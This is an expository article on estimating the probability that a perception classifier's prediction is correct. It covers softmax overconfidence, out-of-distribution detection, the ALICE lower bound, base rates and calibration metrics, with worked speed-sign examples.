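# Estimating the probability that a perception model's prediction is correct

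## What does it mean to estimate the probability that a prediction is correct?

Competence estimation is a branch of machine learning that deals with how much to trust a single prediction. It mostly concerns perception models, which turn sensor data such as camera images into a description of the surroundings, such as a pedestrian, a rock or a stop sign. A perception model returns an answer for every input, but once it is running on a robot, the correct answer isn't available for comparison. A competence estimator estimates the probability that each answer is correct. When that probability is low, the robot can slow down, take another picture or call a human.

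*Accurate Layerwise Interpretable Competence Estimation* (Rajendran and LeVine, 2019) introduced the main approach, which multiplies the probability of being correct on a familiar kind of input by the probability that the input is familiar. It treats the product as a lower bound on the probability that the prediction is correct.

### A classifier and its softmax output

A classifier is a model that sorts each input into one of a fixed list of classes. In *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image*, Pohland and Tomlin (2024) trained one on photographs of German speed-limit signs of 30 km/h and higher. Their test photographs also included the rarer 20 km/h sign. The classifier has no class for 20 km/h, so any class it predicts for that sign is wrong.

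A neural network processes a picture in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The feature vector is the list produced by an inner layer, usually the last one before the output. Pictures that look alike to the network have feature vectors that are close together. The "2" on the 20 sign looks very similar to a "3", as Pohland and Tomlin remark, so the sign's feature vector may well lie among those of the 30 signs.

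The output layer turns the feature vector into one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function then converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$S_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest $S_i$. This value, called the softmax score, looks like the probability that the prediction is correct, and many systems use it that way.

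Two properties of the formula are reasons for caution. First, the exponential exaggerates differences between logits. Logits of 5, 2 and 1 give the top class a score of 0.94, and doubling all three raises it to 0.997 without changing the order of the classes. Second, the scores sum to one over the *listed* classes only. When the input is the 20 sign, which is not a listed class, the network distributes all the probability among wrong answers, and "30" may receive 0.9 merely because a 2 looks more like a 3 than an 8.

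In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its softmax score averaged 91%. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, their network's wrong answers had an average score of 80%. Correct answers still tended to score higher than wrong ones, so the softmax score has some use for ranking predictions even where its value is misleading. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described it as a hard baseline to beat in that role.

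*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the overconfidence occurs in a large family of networks. The units of a ReLU network output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes an affine function (a linear function plus a constant) in each. If an input $x$ is multiplied by an ever larger number $\alpha$, then $\alpha x$ eventually stays inside a single region, where every logit changes at a constant rate as $\alpha$ grows. Unless two classes share the same linear part, the gap between the largest logit and the rest grows without limit for almost every $x$, and the softmax score of that largest logit tends to 1. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common correction, does not prevent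 this.

Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded. But it does show that nothing in the architecture makes confidence fall with distance from the training data. Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, whose logits shrink with distance from the training examples, gives nearly equal scores to all classes far away. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding an output class that dominates the original ones far from the data.

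### Familiar inputs, unfamiliar inputs and the sources of error

"Far from the training data" can be stated more generally in terms of probability distributions. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), training images come from a distribution $P$, the in-distribution, and test images come from a mixture of $P$ and another distribution $Q$. An input from $Q$ is out-of-distribution, or OOD. A new photograph of a 30 sign taken under the same conditions as the old ones is in-distribution, while the 20 sign and a photograph of a cow are both OOD. Real cases can be harder to categorize. A 30 sign half covered in snow belongs to a known class, but if every training photograph was taken in summer, it comes from a different distribution.

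Unfamiliar inputs are only one reason why a prediction may fail. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, separate three sources of uncertainty:

- **Data uncertainty** lies in the inputs themselves, through noise or overlap between classes. In a badly blurred photograph a 30 and an 80 may look identical, and no amount of further training data will tell them apart.
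- **Model uncertainty** comes from a poor fit between the network's parameters and the data. If the training set held only a handful of 120 signs, the network may misread a perfectly sharp one. More examples reduce this kind.
- **Distributional uncertainty** comes from a mismatch between training and test inputs. The 20 sign is the example.

Malinin and Gales call the first a "known-unknown", since a well-trained model can correctly identify an input as ambiguous, and the last an "unknown-unknown". The division is partly a matter of convention. Bayesian methods, which average the predictions of many plausible parameter settings, count a shift in the inputs as part of model uncertainty, which they measure by how much the settings disagree. If every setting gives 30 and 80 equal odds, the picture is ambiguous. If half the settings put nearly all the probability on 30 and the other half on 80,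 the training data were not enough to determine the answer. A single softmax output cannot distinguish these cases, because a blurred familiar sign and an unfamiliar sign can both produce nearly equal scores. The difference matters in practice because only the unfamiliar sign is a reason to collect new training data.

### Competence

All three sources bear on one quantity. Write $f(X)$ for the true class of an input $X$ and $\hat f(X)$ for the class that the model predicts. Pohland and Tomlin define competence as

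$$C(X) = P\big(\hat f(X) = f(X) \,\big|\, X\big),$$

the probability that the prediction is correct, given this input. The word "probability" needs a little care. The sign in the photograph either is a 30 or it isn't, and once someone reveals the label, the model was simply right or wrong. The probability expresses what remains uncertain while the label is hidden. A *competence score* is an estimate of $C(X)$, or of a lower bound on it, computed without the label.

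Competence is defined for a single input, and the expected accuracy on a dataset is the mean of its inputs' competences. Suppose that of 1,000 test photographs, 900 are clear, with a competence of 0.99 each, and 100 are blurred, with a competence of 0.59 each. The expected accuracy is 95%, which is too low for the clear photographs and much too high for the blurred ones. Accuracy can also change when the classifier is used somewhere new. In a town where one sign in ten is a 20, if the classifier misreads every 20 and remains 95% accurate on the other signs, its accuracy drops to 85.5%. This drop could not have been predicted from the original test.

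In *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception*, Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues trained seven kinds of classifier to tell German stop signs from "lorries prohibited" signs, and all seven scored perfectly on 400 held-out examples. They then showed the classifiers five kinds of sign that were absent from training, and measured the uncertainty of the outputs by normalised entropy, which runs from 0 (all probability on one class) to 1 (equal shares). No classifier could label these signs correctly, so high entropy was the better response. Despite their identical test scores, the classifiers differed widely in their uncertainty. Mean entropy per sign ranged from 0.008 to 0.059 for LogitBoost, a boosting method, and from 0.55 to 0.93 for a Gaussian process classifier, which averages over many possible boundaries between the classes. An entropy of 0.02 corresponds to a split of about 99.8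 to 0.2. The classifiers were most confident overall on the 70 km/h sign, which the paper attributes to its resemblance to the lorry sign.

### Tolerance and risk

Being exactly right is sometimes too strict a demand, or the wrong one. Rajendran and LeVine therefore define competence in a more general form with three adjustable parts. The error function $\mathcal{E}$ measures how far the prediction lies from the truth. The tolerance $\delta$ fixes how much error is acceptable. The risk threshold $\varepsilon$ fixes how probable an acceptable error has to be. A model is $\delta$-$\varepsilon$ competent at $x$ if

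$$p\big(\mathcal{E}(f(x), \hat f(x)) < \delta \,\big|\, x, \hat f\big) > \varepsilon .$$

Ordinary confidence, the probability that the predicted class is the true one, is a special case. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the 0-1 error, which is 0 when the classes agree and 1 when they differ, and let $\delta$ be any number strictly between 0 and 1. The error is then below $\delta$ exactly when the prediction is correct, so the left-hand side becomes $C(x)$.

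The competence of the same prediction can change with the choice of error function and tolerance. Suppose the classifier reads a hazy speed-limit sign as 50, while the true probabilities are 0.7 for 50, 0.2 for 60 and 0.1 for 80. Under 0-1 error, its competence is 0.7. If the error is instead the difference in km/h and the tolerance is 15, reading a 60 as a 50 is acceptable, so competence rises to 0.9. With $\varepsilon = 0.8$, the model fails the first standard but passes the second. The error may also depend on the full softmax output. For example, cross-entropy error is the negative logarithm of the score on the true class, so a tolerance of 0.2 requires that score to be more than about 0.82.

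Rajendran and LeVine set the error to infinity whenever the true class is missing from the classifier's list. The 20 sign is not on the list, so reading it as a 30 falls outside every tolerance, even though the driver would be only 10 km/h out. This is a cautious choice, and an engineer who cares more about speeds than labels might reasonably define the error differently.

### How to grade a score

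Researchers evaluate competence scores on labeled data. They check whether correct predictions get higher scores than incorrect ones, and whether the scores match how often predictions are correct. A score can have either property without the other.

The second property is calibration. If a classifier makes 200 predictions with a score of 0.9 and 180 of them are correct, the score is calibrated at that level. If only 140 are correct, it is overconfident. Calibration alone is not enough, because a classifier that is right 90% of the time could give every prediction a score of 0.9 and be perfectly calibrated on average, but its scores would not show which predictions are more likely to be wrong.

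AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores rank correct predictions above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, a model might read five speed-limit signs with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30, and get the third and fifth wrong. Pairing each of the three correct readings with each of the two wrong ones gives six pairs. The correct reading has the higher score in five of them (the exception is 0.60 against 0.70), so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, so halving all five scores would leave it unchanged even though the scores would then be badly calibrated.

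To compute average precision, we go down the list from the highest score and, at each correct reading, record the share of readings so far that are correct. These shares are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and their mean is 0.92. Unlike AUROC, average precision depends on how common the two groups are, because a random ordering scores roughly the share of positives. Hendrycks and Gimpel give an example using the closely related area under the precision-recall curve. Their digit classifier erred on 1.7% of test images. With correct answers as the positives, the softmax score reached 100%, which shows little about how well it separates correct answers from errors because chance already gives 98%. With errors as the positives, it reached 48%, against 1.7% for chance.

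The false positive rate at 95% true positives measures how well a score detects unfamiliar inputs. If the threshold is set so that 95 of 100 familiar signs pass, and 34 of 100 unfamiliar signs also pass, the rate is 34%. The rate can be high even when the AUROC is good. In one test by Liang and colleagues, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and crops from Tiny ImageNet as the unfamiliar one, the plain softmax score had an AUROC of 95.3% but a false positive rate of 34.7%. Their own method, ODIN, divides the logits by a constant and slightly alters the pixels before computing the softmax score. It cut the rate to 4.3%. They tuned it on 1,000 images from the same unfamiliar set, which a robot would not have in advance, though they report that the choice of tuning set mattered little.

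Ranking predictions is enough for a system that only has to discard the most doubtful ones, but a robot that weighs the consequences of its actions needs accurate probabilities. Grimmett and colleagues consider a vehicle that can stop or go, where a collision is far worse than a needless stop. If a collision is 99 times as bad, the vehicle minimizes its expected loss by stopping whenever the probability of an obstacle exceeds 0.01. If a score ranks all scenes perfectly but gives 0.005 when the true probability is 0.05, the vehicle will go when it should stop.

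### Work before 2019

Robotics researchers had been calling for something like a competence score for several years. In *Knowing When We Don't Know* (2013), Grimmett, Paul and colleagues asked for classifiers with "introspective capacity", meaning that they reserve high confidence for predictions that deserve it. *Introspective Perception* (2016) instead proposed training a separate system to predict a vision system's failures from the raw sensor data, without relying on the vision system's own uncertainty. According to *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021), researchers at first wanted a perception algorithm to predict only whether its output would contain errors, and later wanted the probability of those errors.

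Two methods from 2018 came closest to later work. One is the Trust Score, which Jiang, Kim and colleagues introduced in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (2018). The method first removes outliers from each class of training examples. For a new input, it then divides the distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one by the distance to the predicted class. If a sign classified as 30 lies 4 units from the 30s and 6 from the 80s, the score is 1.5. A score below 1 means that another class is closer, so the prediction may be wrong. The score outperformed the classifiers' own confidence on small benchmark datasets with few dimensions. On images it brought little or no improvement, and Jiang and colleagues call the result on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, essentially negative. Their theorem links high scores to agreement with the best possible classifier and low scores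 to disagreement with it, but even that classifier makes errors where classes overlap, so a high score does not guarantee a correct prediction.

In *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes*, Chen, Navrátil and colleagues (2018) trained a second model, a meta-model, to predict whether an image network's final answer was correct. They attached a linear classifier, or probe, to each layer of the network and used the outputs of all the probes as the meta-model's input. They trained the meta-model on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images held out from the network's training data. With clean labels, the best meta-model and the softmax score both had an AUROC of 0.91. When the researchers corrupted 30% of the training labels, the AUROC was 0.88 for the meta-model and 0.74 for the softmax score. When they also mixed in images from classes the network had not been trained on,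 it was 0.84 for the meta-model and 0.72 for the softmax score.

Rajendran and LeVine objected that both methods only rank predictions. This is clearly true of the Trust Score, since a ratio of 1.5 does not correspond to any particular percentage. The objection is slightly unfair to the meta-model, which outputs an estimated probability that the network is correct, but Chen and colleagues evaluated only how well it ranked predictions and did not assess its calibration. Rajendran and LeVine also noted that neither method accounts explicitly for all three sources of uncertainty or allows an error function other than right or wrong. They wanted a score that did both, could be read as a probability, and needed no OOD examples for training.

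## Why is the product of two probabilities a lower bound, and what does it promise?

A classifier's developers usually have labeled examples only from the training distribution, so they can measure how often the classifier is right on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones. The lower bound therefore includes only the part of competence that they can estimate from familiar data.

Let $D$ be the event that an input $x$ is in-distribution. We can be uncertain about $D$ even when we have the image. For example, a blurred speed-limit sign might come from the roads where the developers took their training photographs, or from a town whose signs are not in the training data.

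### The derivation

A correct prediction is either a correct prediction on an in-distribution input or a correct prediction on an OOD input. Both cannot happen at once, so their probabilities add up to the competence:

$$C(x) = P(\text{correct}, D \mid x) + P(\text{correct}, \text{not } D \mid x).$$

Neither term can be negative, so dropping the OOD term can only lower the total. The remaining term factors by the definition of conditional probability:

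$$C(x) \;\ge\; P(\text{correct} \mid x, D)\; P(D \mid x).$$

Pohland and Tomlin use this version. The left factor is the conditional correctness, and the right factor is the in-distribution probability. Multiplying them doesn't require the two events to be independent, because the left factor is already conditioned on $D$.

Rajendran and LeVine derive the bound for any error function $\mathcal{E}$ and tolerance $\delta$. They start by summing over the classes $c$ to which $x$ might truly belong:

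$$p(\mathcal{E} < \delta \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(\mathcal{E} < \delta \mid c, x)\, p(c \mid x).$$

Classes missing from the classifier's list contribute nothing, because the error on them is infinite by definition. For a listed class, the error is a known number as soon as $c$ is fixed, so $p(\mathcal{E} < \delta \mid c, x)$ is 1 if that number is below $\delta$ and 0 otherwise. Splitting $p(c \mid x)$ according to $D$ and dropping the OOD part leaves

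$$p(\mathcal{E} < \delta \mid x) \;\ge\; P(D \mid x) \sum_{c \text{ listed}} \mathbb{1}\big[\mathcal{E}(c, \hat f(x)) < \delta\big]\, p(c \mid x, D),$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't. The sum is the total probability of the classes for which the prediction would be close enough. Under 0-1 error only the predicted class qualifies, and the formula reduces to the simpler one.

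For the hazy sign that the classifier read as 50, competence was 0.9 with a tolerance of 15 km/h and 0.7 if only an exact reading counts. If those figures hold for in-distribution signs and the in-distribution probability is 0.6, the lower bounds are 0.54 and 0.42.

Rajendran and LeVine consider the OOD term intractable because they assume that nobody can know from in-distribution training data alone whether the model will be competent on OOD inputs. They set the term to zero to "err on the side of caution", since they would rather call a competent model incompetent than the reverse. They call the resulting estimate the ALICE score, after the initials of their paper's title.

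Rajendran and LeVine also describe dropping the OOD term as an "inductive bias" that the model is not competent on OOD inputs. The product is a lower bound however well the model does on those inputs. It assumes that the model is always wrong on them only when it is used as an *estimate* of competence. They use it as an estimate when they test its calibration, and it can pass that test only if the dropped term is close to zero.

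### The size of the gap

The gap between competence and the bound is the dropped term, which factors in the same way:

$$C(x) - P(\text{correct} \mid x, D)\,P(D \mid x) = P(\text{correct} \mid x, \text{not } D)\; P(\text{not } D \mid x).$$

A probability is at most 1, so the gap is at most $P(\text{not } D \mid x) = 1 - P(D \mid x)$.

Suppose the conditional correctness is 0.95 and the in-distribution probability is 0.6. The bound is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. Competence can exceed it by at most 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so competence lies between 0.57 and 0.97. If the model is right on 70% of out-of-distribution inputs, the gap is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and competence is 0.85.

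A high score is therefore much more informative than a low one. At an in-distribution probability of 0.99, the bound is within 0.01 of the true competence. At 0.1, with the same conditional correctness, competence could be anything from 0.095 to 0.995. A robot that proceeds only when the chance of an error is below 5% can safely proceed on a score above 0.95 if both probabilities are exact. At a score of 0.57 it has to stop, even though the actual chance of an error may be below 5%.

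The size of the gap depends mostly on the kind of unfamiliarity. When the true class is missing from the classifier's list, as with the 20 km/h sign, the model cannot be right. If every OOD input is of this kind, the gap is zero and the product equals competence. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) derives the same product for a classifier with one extra class for all OOD inputs. If this classifier is ideally trained, its highest probability among the ordinary classes is the in-distribution probability times the highest class probability given $D$.

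The bound is loose for familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions, such as new weather, which researchers call covariate shift. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps, and their network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%. If a perfect detector assigned every brightened image an in-distribution probability of zero, the bound would be zero for all of them. That bound is valid, but it would not distinguish the least brightened images, 80.4% of which the network classifies correctly, from the brightest ones, most of which it misclassifies.

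Guérin and colleagues also simulated a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every OOD input and accepts everything else. When the OOD inputs belonged to unseen classes, every rejected prediction was wrong. But in most of these experiments the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors were on familiar inputs. This is a good reason to include conditional correctness in the formula. With blurred, brightened or pixelated images, the detector also rejected a substantial share of correct predictions. The product shares this fault because its other factor, the probability that the input is in-distribution, is low for such images even when the prediction is correct.

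Zero is not the only possible value for the unknown accuracy on OOD inputs. Outlier exposure is a training method that shows a classifier extra OOD images and teaches it to give all $K$ classes equal probability on them. According to Bitterwolf and colleagues, the ideal classifier trained this way has a softmax score of

$$P(D \mid x)\,\max_c p(c \mid x, D) + \frac{1}{K}\big(1 - P(D \mid x)\big).$$

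As an estimate of competence, this formula assumes that the model is as accurate as a random guess on out-of-distribution inputs, instead of always wrong. With ten classes, the 0.57 in the example becomes 0.61. The assumed accuracy of 10% is too high for the 20 sign and too low for the brightened images, where even the worst accuracy was well above 10%. The choice of formula can also change which of two predictions ranks higher. For example, one input might have an in-distribution probability of 0.9 and a conditional correctness of 0.6, while a second has 0.55 and 0.95. The first ranks higher by the plain product, 0.54 to 0.52, but with the random-guess term and ten classes, the second ranks higher, 0.57 to 0.55.

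### Estimates in place of probabilities

The inequality holds for the true probabilities, which a robot doesn't have. Both pairs of researchers therefore estimate the conditional probability of correctness with a simple second classifier, and the in-distribution probability from distances between feature vectors. Pohland and Tomlin still write "≥" for the estimates, but Rajendran and LeVine's "≳" is more accurate, because the product can exceed competence if either estimate is too high.

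Suppose that the true conditional correctness is 0.80 but the estimate is 0.95, while the in-distribution probability of 0.6 is exact. The score is again 0.57. If the OOD inputs are familiar signs in snow and the model reads 70% of them correctly, competence is 0.48 + 0.28 = 0.76, so 0.57 is still a valid lower bound. The dropped term, 0.28, more than offsets the overestimate. If the OOD inputs are signs of unseen classes, the dropped term is zero and competence is only 0.48, so the score is too high. In that case, any overestimate of conditional correctness makes the bound invalid unless the estimated in-distribution probability is low enough to compensate.

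Overestimates on unseen classes do occur. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and showed it dogs. The network was 95% accurate on those three classes, but its feature vectors for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, because training had not required it to tell the two animals apart. Detecting the dogs by Mahalanobis distance (the distance from a feature vector to the centre of a class, in units of the class's spread) gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. A competence score built on those distances would give a typical dog the same score as a familiar cat, although every prediction on a dog is wrong.

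### The base rate

The in-distribution probability looks like a property of the picture, but it also depends on where the picture comes from. Let $b$ be the base rate, the share of in-distribution inputs among everything the robot encounters. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ be the densities of $x$ under the in-distribution and under the distribution of OOD inputs. Bayes' rule gives

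$$P(D \mid x) = \frac{b\, p_{\text{in}}(x)}{b\, p_{\text{in}}(x) + (1-b)\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

Suppose an image is four times as probable under the in-distribution as under the OOD distribution. If 99% of the robot's inputs are in-distribution, then $P(D \mid x)$ is 0.997. If half of them are, it is 0.80, and if only 10% are, it is 0.31. With a conditional correctness of 0.95, the bound on the same prediction is 0.95, 0.76 or 0.29. The image does not determine which of these is right, so someone has to know or guess how often the robot meets unfamiliar things.

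Research on OOD detection has mostly been able to ignore this problem, because changing the base rate doesn't affect AUROC. It changes every value of $P(D \mid x)$ but not the order of the inputs. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), which looks for unfamiliar objects pixel by pixel, sets the base rate to one half. That works for ranking pixels, but the resulting probabilities would be far off on an ordinary road, where nearly every pixel shows something familiar.

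The density of OOD inputs is even harder to obtain, because "everything else" is not a well-defined population. A common shortcut is to look only at $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and call an input unfamiliar when this is low. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) gives a small example where this fails. The training data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the OOD data follow a much narrower one with the same mean. The OOD points lie near the peak of the training density, so their density under $p_{\text{in}}$ is on average higher than that of the training data. The paper also cites earlier work in which a density model trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own test images.

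The shortcut is equivalent to setting $p_{\text{out}}$ to a constant, which Christopher Bishop suggested in 1994. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that ranking inputs by training density is optimal when OOD inputs are spread evenly over the space, and argues that this can hold for some representations of images. In the space of raw pixels, however, evenly spread inputs are random noise. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that learning to tell photographs from noise does little to help a model recognize photographs of unknown objects.

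Real OOD examples aren't enough either, because later ones may not resemble them. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "unseen" class. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

So every value of $P(D \mid x)$ depends on a base rate and a distribution of OOD inputs, even if they are unstated. Rajendran and LeVine's estimate uses only training data and includes neither. It measures how unusual an input would be among the training examples, not the probability in the derivation.

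### When the labelling rule stays the same

There is a more basic doubt about multiplying by the in-distribution probability at all. Call the probability of each true class, given the picture, the labelling rule. Suppose that this rule is the same inside and outside the training distribution. A picture of a snow-covered 30 sign, for example, shows a 30 sign whether or not the training set contained any winter photographs. Once $x$ is known, $D$ then adds no information about the label, nor about whether the prediction is correct:

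$$P(\text{correct} \mid x, D) = P(\text{correct} \mid x, \text{not } D) = C(x).$$

The conditional correctness is already the answer, and multiplying it by anything below 1 only makes it worse. With factors of 0.95 and 0.6, competence is 0.95 and the bound is still 0.57. (The earlier figure of 70% on unfamiliar inputs assumed that the rule differs outside the training distribution, or that $x$ leaves out some of what the picture shows.)

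The labelling rule can differ between the training roads and elsewhere when some classes are missing from training. Suppose the first digit of a blurred sign could be a 2 or a 3. If the sign comes from the training roads, which have no 20 signs, it must be a 30. Elsewhere it may well be a 20. The label therefore depends on $D$, and the product works as intended in the derivation.

For familiar objects in new conditions, including the in-distribution probability is a practical choice. The estimate of conditional correctness comes from familiar examples and may be badly wrong far from them, so it seems wise to discount it there. But the derivation doesn't justify a discount of exactly $P(D \mid x)$. The discount could just as well be the square or square root of that probability, and only experiments can show which works best.

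An anonymous reviewer of Rajendran and LeVine's paper raised the related objection that the in-distribution term evaluates the data instead of the model and could be attached to any classifier. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) make this objection precise in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*. The best possible score for detecting OOD inputs is the density ratio $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$, which contains neither the labelling rule nor the error function and so doesn't depend on whether the model is right.

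They also tested whether methods that are good at finding unfamiliar inputs are good at finding unreliable predictions. They compared fourteen methods on CIFAR-10H, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with about fifty human labels per image, which show how ambiguous each image is. These labels let them compute a prediction's regret, the part of its expected error that the best possible predictor would avoid. The methods' ranking at identifying regret had a correlation of only 0.18 with their ranking at detecting OOD images similar to CIFAR-10, and 0.04 with their ranking at detecting dissimilar ones. The agreement was better on a set of face photographs labeled by apparent age (0.64 and 0.47). Because these figures compare whole methods, we can infer little from them about any single image, but they are a reason not to assume that a good familiarity score is also a good discount.

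The argument from a shared labelling rule can fail when $x$ is a feature vector, as it usually is in practice, because the network discards much of the picture in computing it. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the feature vectors of a cat and a dog coincided, although the animals are easy to tell apart in the original pictures. Given only such a vector, $D$ matters a great deal, because the prediction "cat" is right for the familiar animal and wrong for the unfamiliar one. The two animals can't be told apart from the vector, so the density ratio is 1 and, by Bayes' rule, $P(D \mid x)$ is the base rate. If half of the animals with such vectors are dogs and the conditional correctness is 0.95, the correct score is 0.475 for cats and dogs alike. An estimator that uses only the distance to the training data and ignores the base rate would put it close to 0.95.

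Guérin and colleagues conclude from such mismatches that researchers should judge a monitoring system by whether it catches the model's errors, not by whether it recognizes OOD inputs. Li and colleagues argue that the usual detectors do not even recognize OOD inputs reliably. Detectors based on feature vectors test whether an input's vector is far from those of the training examples, and detectors based on softmax scores test whether the network is uncertain which of its trained classes applies. Neither test establishes whether the input comes from a different distribution. For mild changes such as noise or a different hospital's scanner, Li and colleagues would often prefer a model that handles the change to one that raises an alarm. The competence score is meant to predict correctness, as Guérin and colleagues recommend, but it relies partly on the detectors that Li and colleagues criticize.

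### What counts as familiar to a model trained on the web?

The boundary of $D$, treated as clear so far, is vague even for small datasets. Guérin and colleagues ask whether a CIFAR-10 image at the first step of brightening is still in-distribution, given that the network classifies four in five such images correctly. They note that only the training examples are unambiguously in-distribution.

The question is harder for models trained on images from all over the web. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) studied CLIP, a model that learns from pairs of images and captions and classifies a picture by matching it to class names that the user supplies. Researchers had often tested such models on sketches and paintings, assuming these were OOD, as they largely are for a model trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.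 Mayilvahanan and colleagues labeled 19,000 random images from LAION-200M, a web dataset of about 200 million images, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. At least 7.9% of the dataset, or 16 million images, were sketches, paintings and other renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. When the classifiers were set less strictly, the estimated share in LAION was 13.9%, and another quarter of the images were ambiguous.

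Including renditions in the training data makes a large difference. A CLIP model trained on 57 million natural images, with renditions filtered out, classified 17.8% of renditions correctly, while one trained on 57 million random images from the same source classified 39.6% correctly. The filtered model did slightly better on natural images, at 39.7% against 37.0%. So web-scale models still do better on images similar to their training data, but a user can hardly tell which images those are without searching through hundreds of millions of them.

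Many researchers have responded by changing the definition. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains that in CLIP-based work, an input is OOD if it belongs to none of the classes the user has named, whatever the model saw in training. A sketch of a cat is in-distribution if the user has named "cat". If the user hasn't named "dog", a photograph of a dog is OOD, even if the training data contained a million photographs of dogs.

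Under this definition, an OOD input has no correct answer on the list, so the dropped term is zero and the product equals competence. But conditional correctness becomes harder to estimate, because it now has to cover snow, sketches and every other condition in which a listed object might appear. An estimate fitted to clear photographs may be much too high for those conditions.

The in-distribution probability is also hard to estimate, even with very large models. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from several networks, using real examples of both ImageNet photographs and photographs of classes not in ImageNet. No practical detector has access to such examples, so they treat the classifier's result as the best that any method using those features could achieve. With features from the largest network they tested, which was trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's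 AUROC was still more than 5 percentage points short of perfect separation.

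## How is the chance of being correct on a familiar input estimated?

Conditional correctness is the easier of the two factors to estimate, because developers usually have plenty of labeled examples of familiar inputs. They can use the model's softmax score, calibrate that score with temperature scaling, or train a second classifier on the model's feature vectors. Rajendran and LeVine use the third method, as do Pohland and Tomlin. Both papers call the second classifier a transfer classifier.

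### Logistic regression on feature vectors

The usual transfer classifier is logistic regression. For each class $c$ it computes a weighted sum of the entries of the feature vector $h$, adds a constant, and puts the results through the softmax function:

$$\hat p(c \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_c \cdot h + b_c}}{\sum_{k} e^{w_k \cdot h + b_k}}$$

To train it, developers leave the network as it is, run labeled images through it and record each image's feature vector $h_i$ and label $y_i$. They then look for the weights and constants that minimize

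$$-\sum_i \log \hat p(y_i \mid h_i) + \lambda \sum_c \lVert w_c \rVert^2 .$$

The first part is large when the true classes get low probabilities. The second part, the regularization term, keeps the weights small, which discourages extreme probabilities.

The estimate of conditional correctness is the transfer classifier's probability for the class that the model predicted, even if the transfer classifier gives another class a higher probability. For example, if the model classifies a sign as "80" and the transfer classifier gives probabilities of 0.85 for "30" and 0.10 for "80", the estimate is 0.10.

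Rajendran and LeVine chose logistic regression because Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had found it to be well calibrated in 2005. Part of the reason is visible in the training objective. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each constant $b_c$ is zero, which works out to

$$\sum_i \hat p(c \mid h_i) = \text{number of training examples in class } c .$$

If 300 of 1,000 training signs are "30" signs, the model's predicted probabilities for "30" average exactly 0.3 over the training set. Without regularization, a similar equation holds for each entry of the feature vector. These equations guarantee only that certain averages are right on the training data, which is weaker than full calibration. But if there are many more examples than weights, the averages should also be nearly right on new data from the same distribution.

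Logistic regression is more overconfident when it is trained on fewer examples. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) proves this for two classes and no regularization, even when the data follow the logistic formula exactly. The overconfidence is roughly proportional to $d/n$, the number of features divided by the number of examples, so with 512 features, going from 50,000 examples to 5,000 makes it about ten times as large. Regularization generally reduces it, although the strength that gives the best accuracy may not give the best calibration.

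A network that has nearly memorized its training images may give them feature vectors that are unusually easy to separate. A transfer classifier fitted to those vectors will treat new images as if they were just as easy to separate. Fitting the classifier to held-out images instead avoids this problem.

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. If one bin has 60 predictions with an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 90%, and the other has 40 with an average confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 75%, the ECE is 5%.

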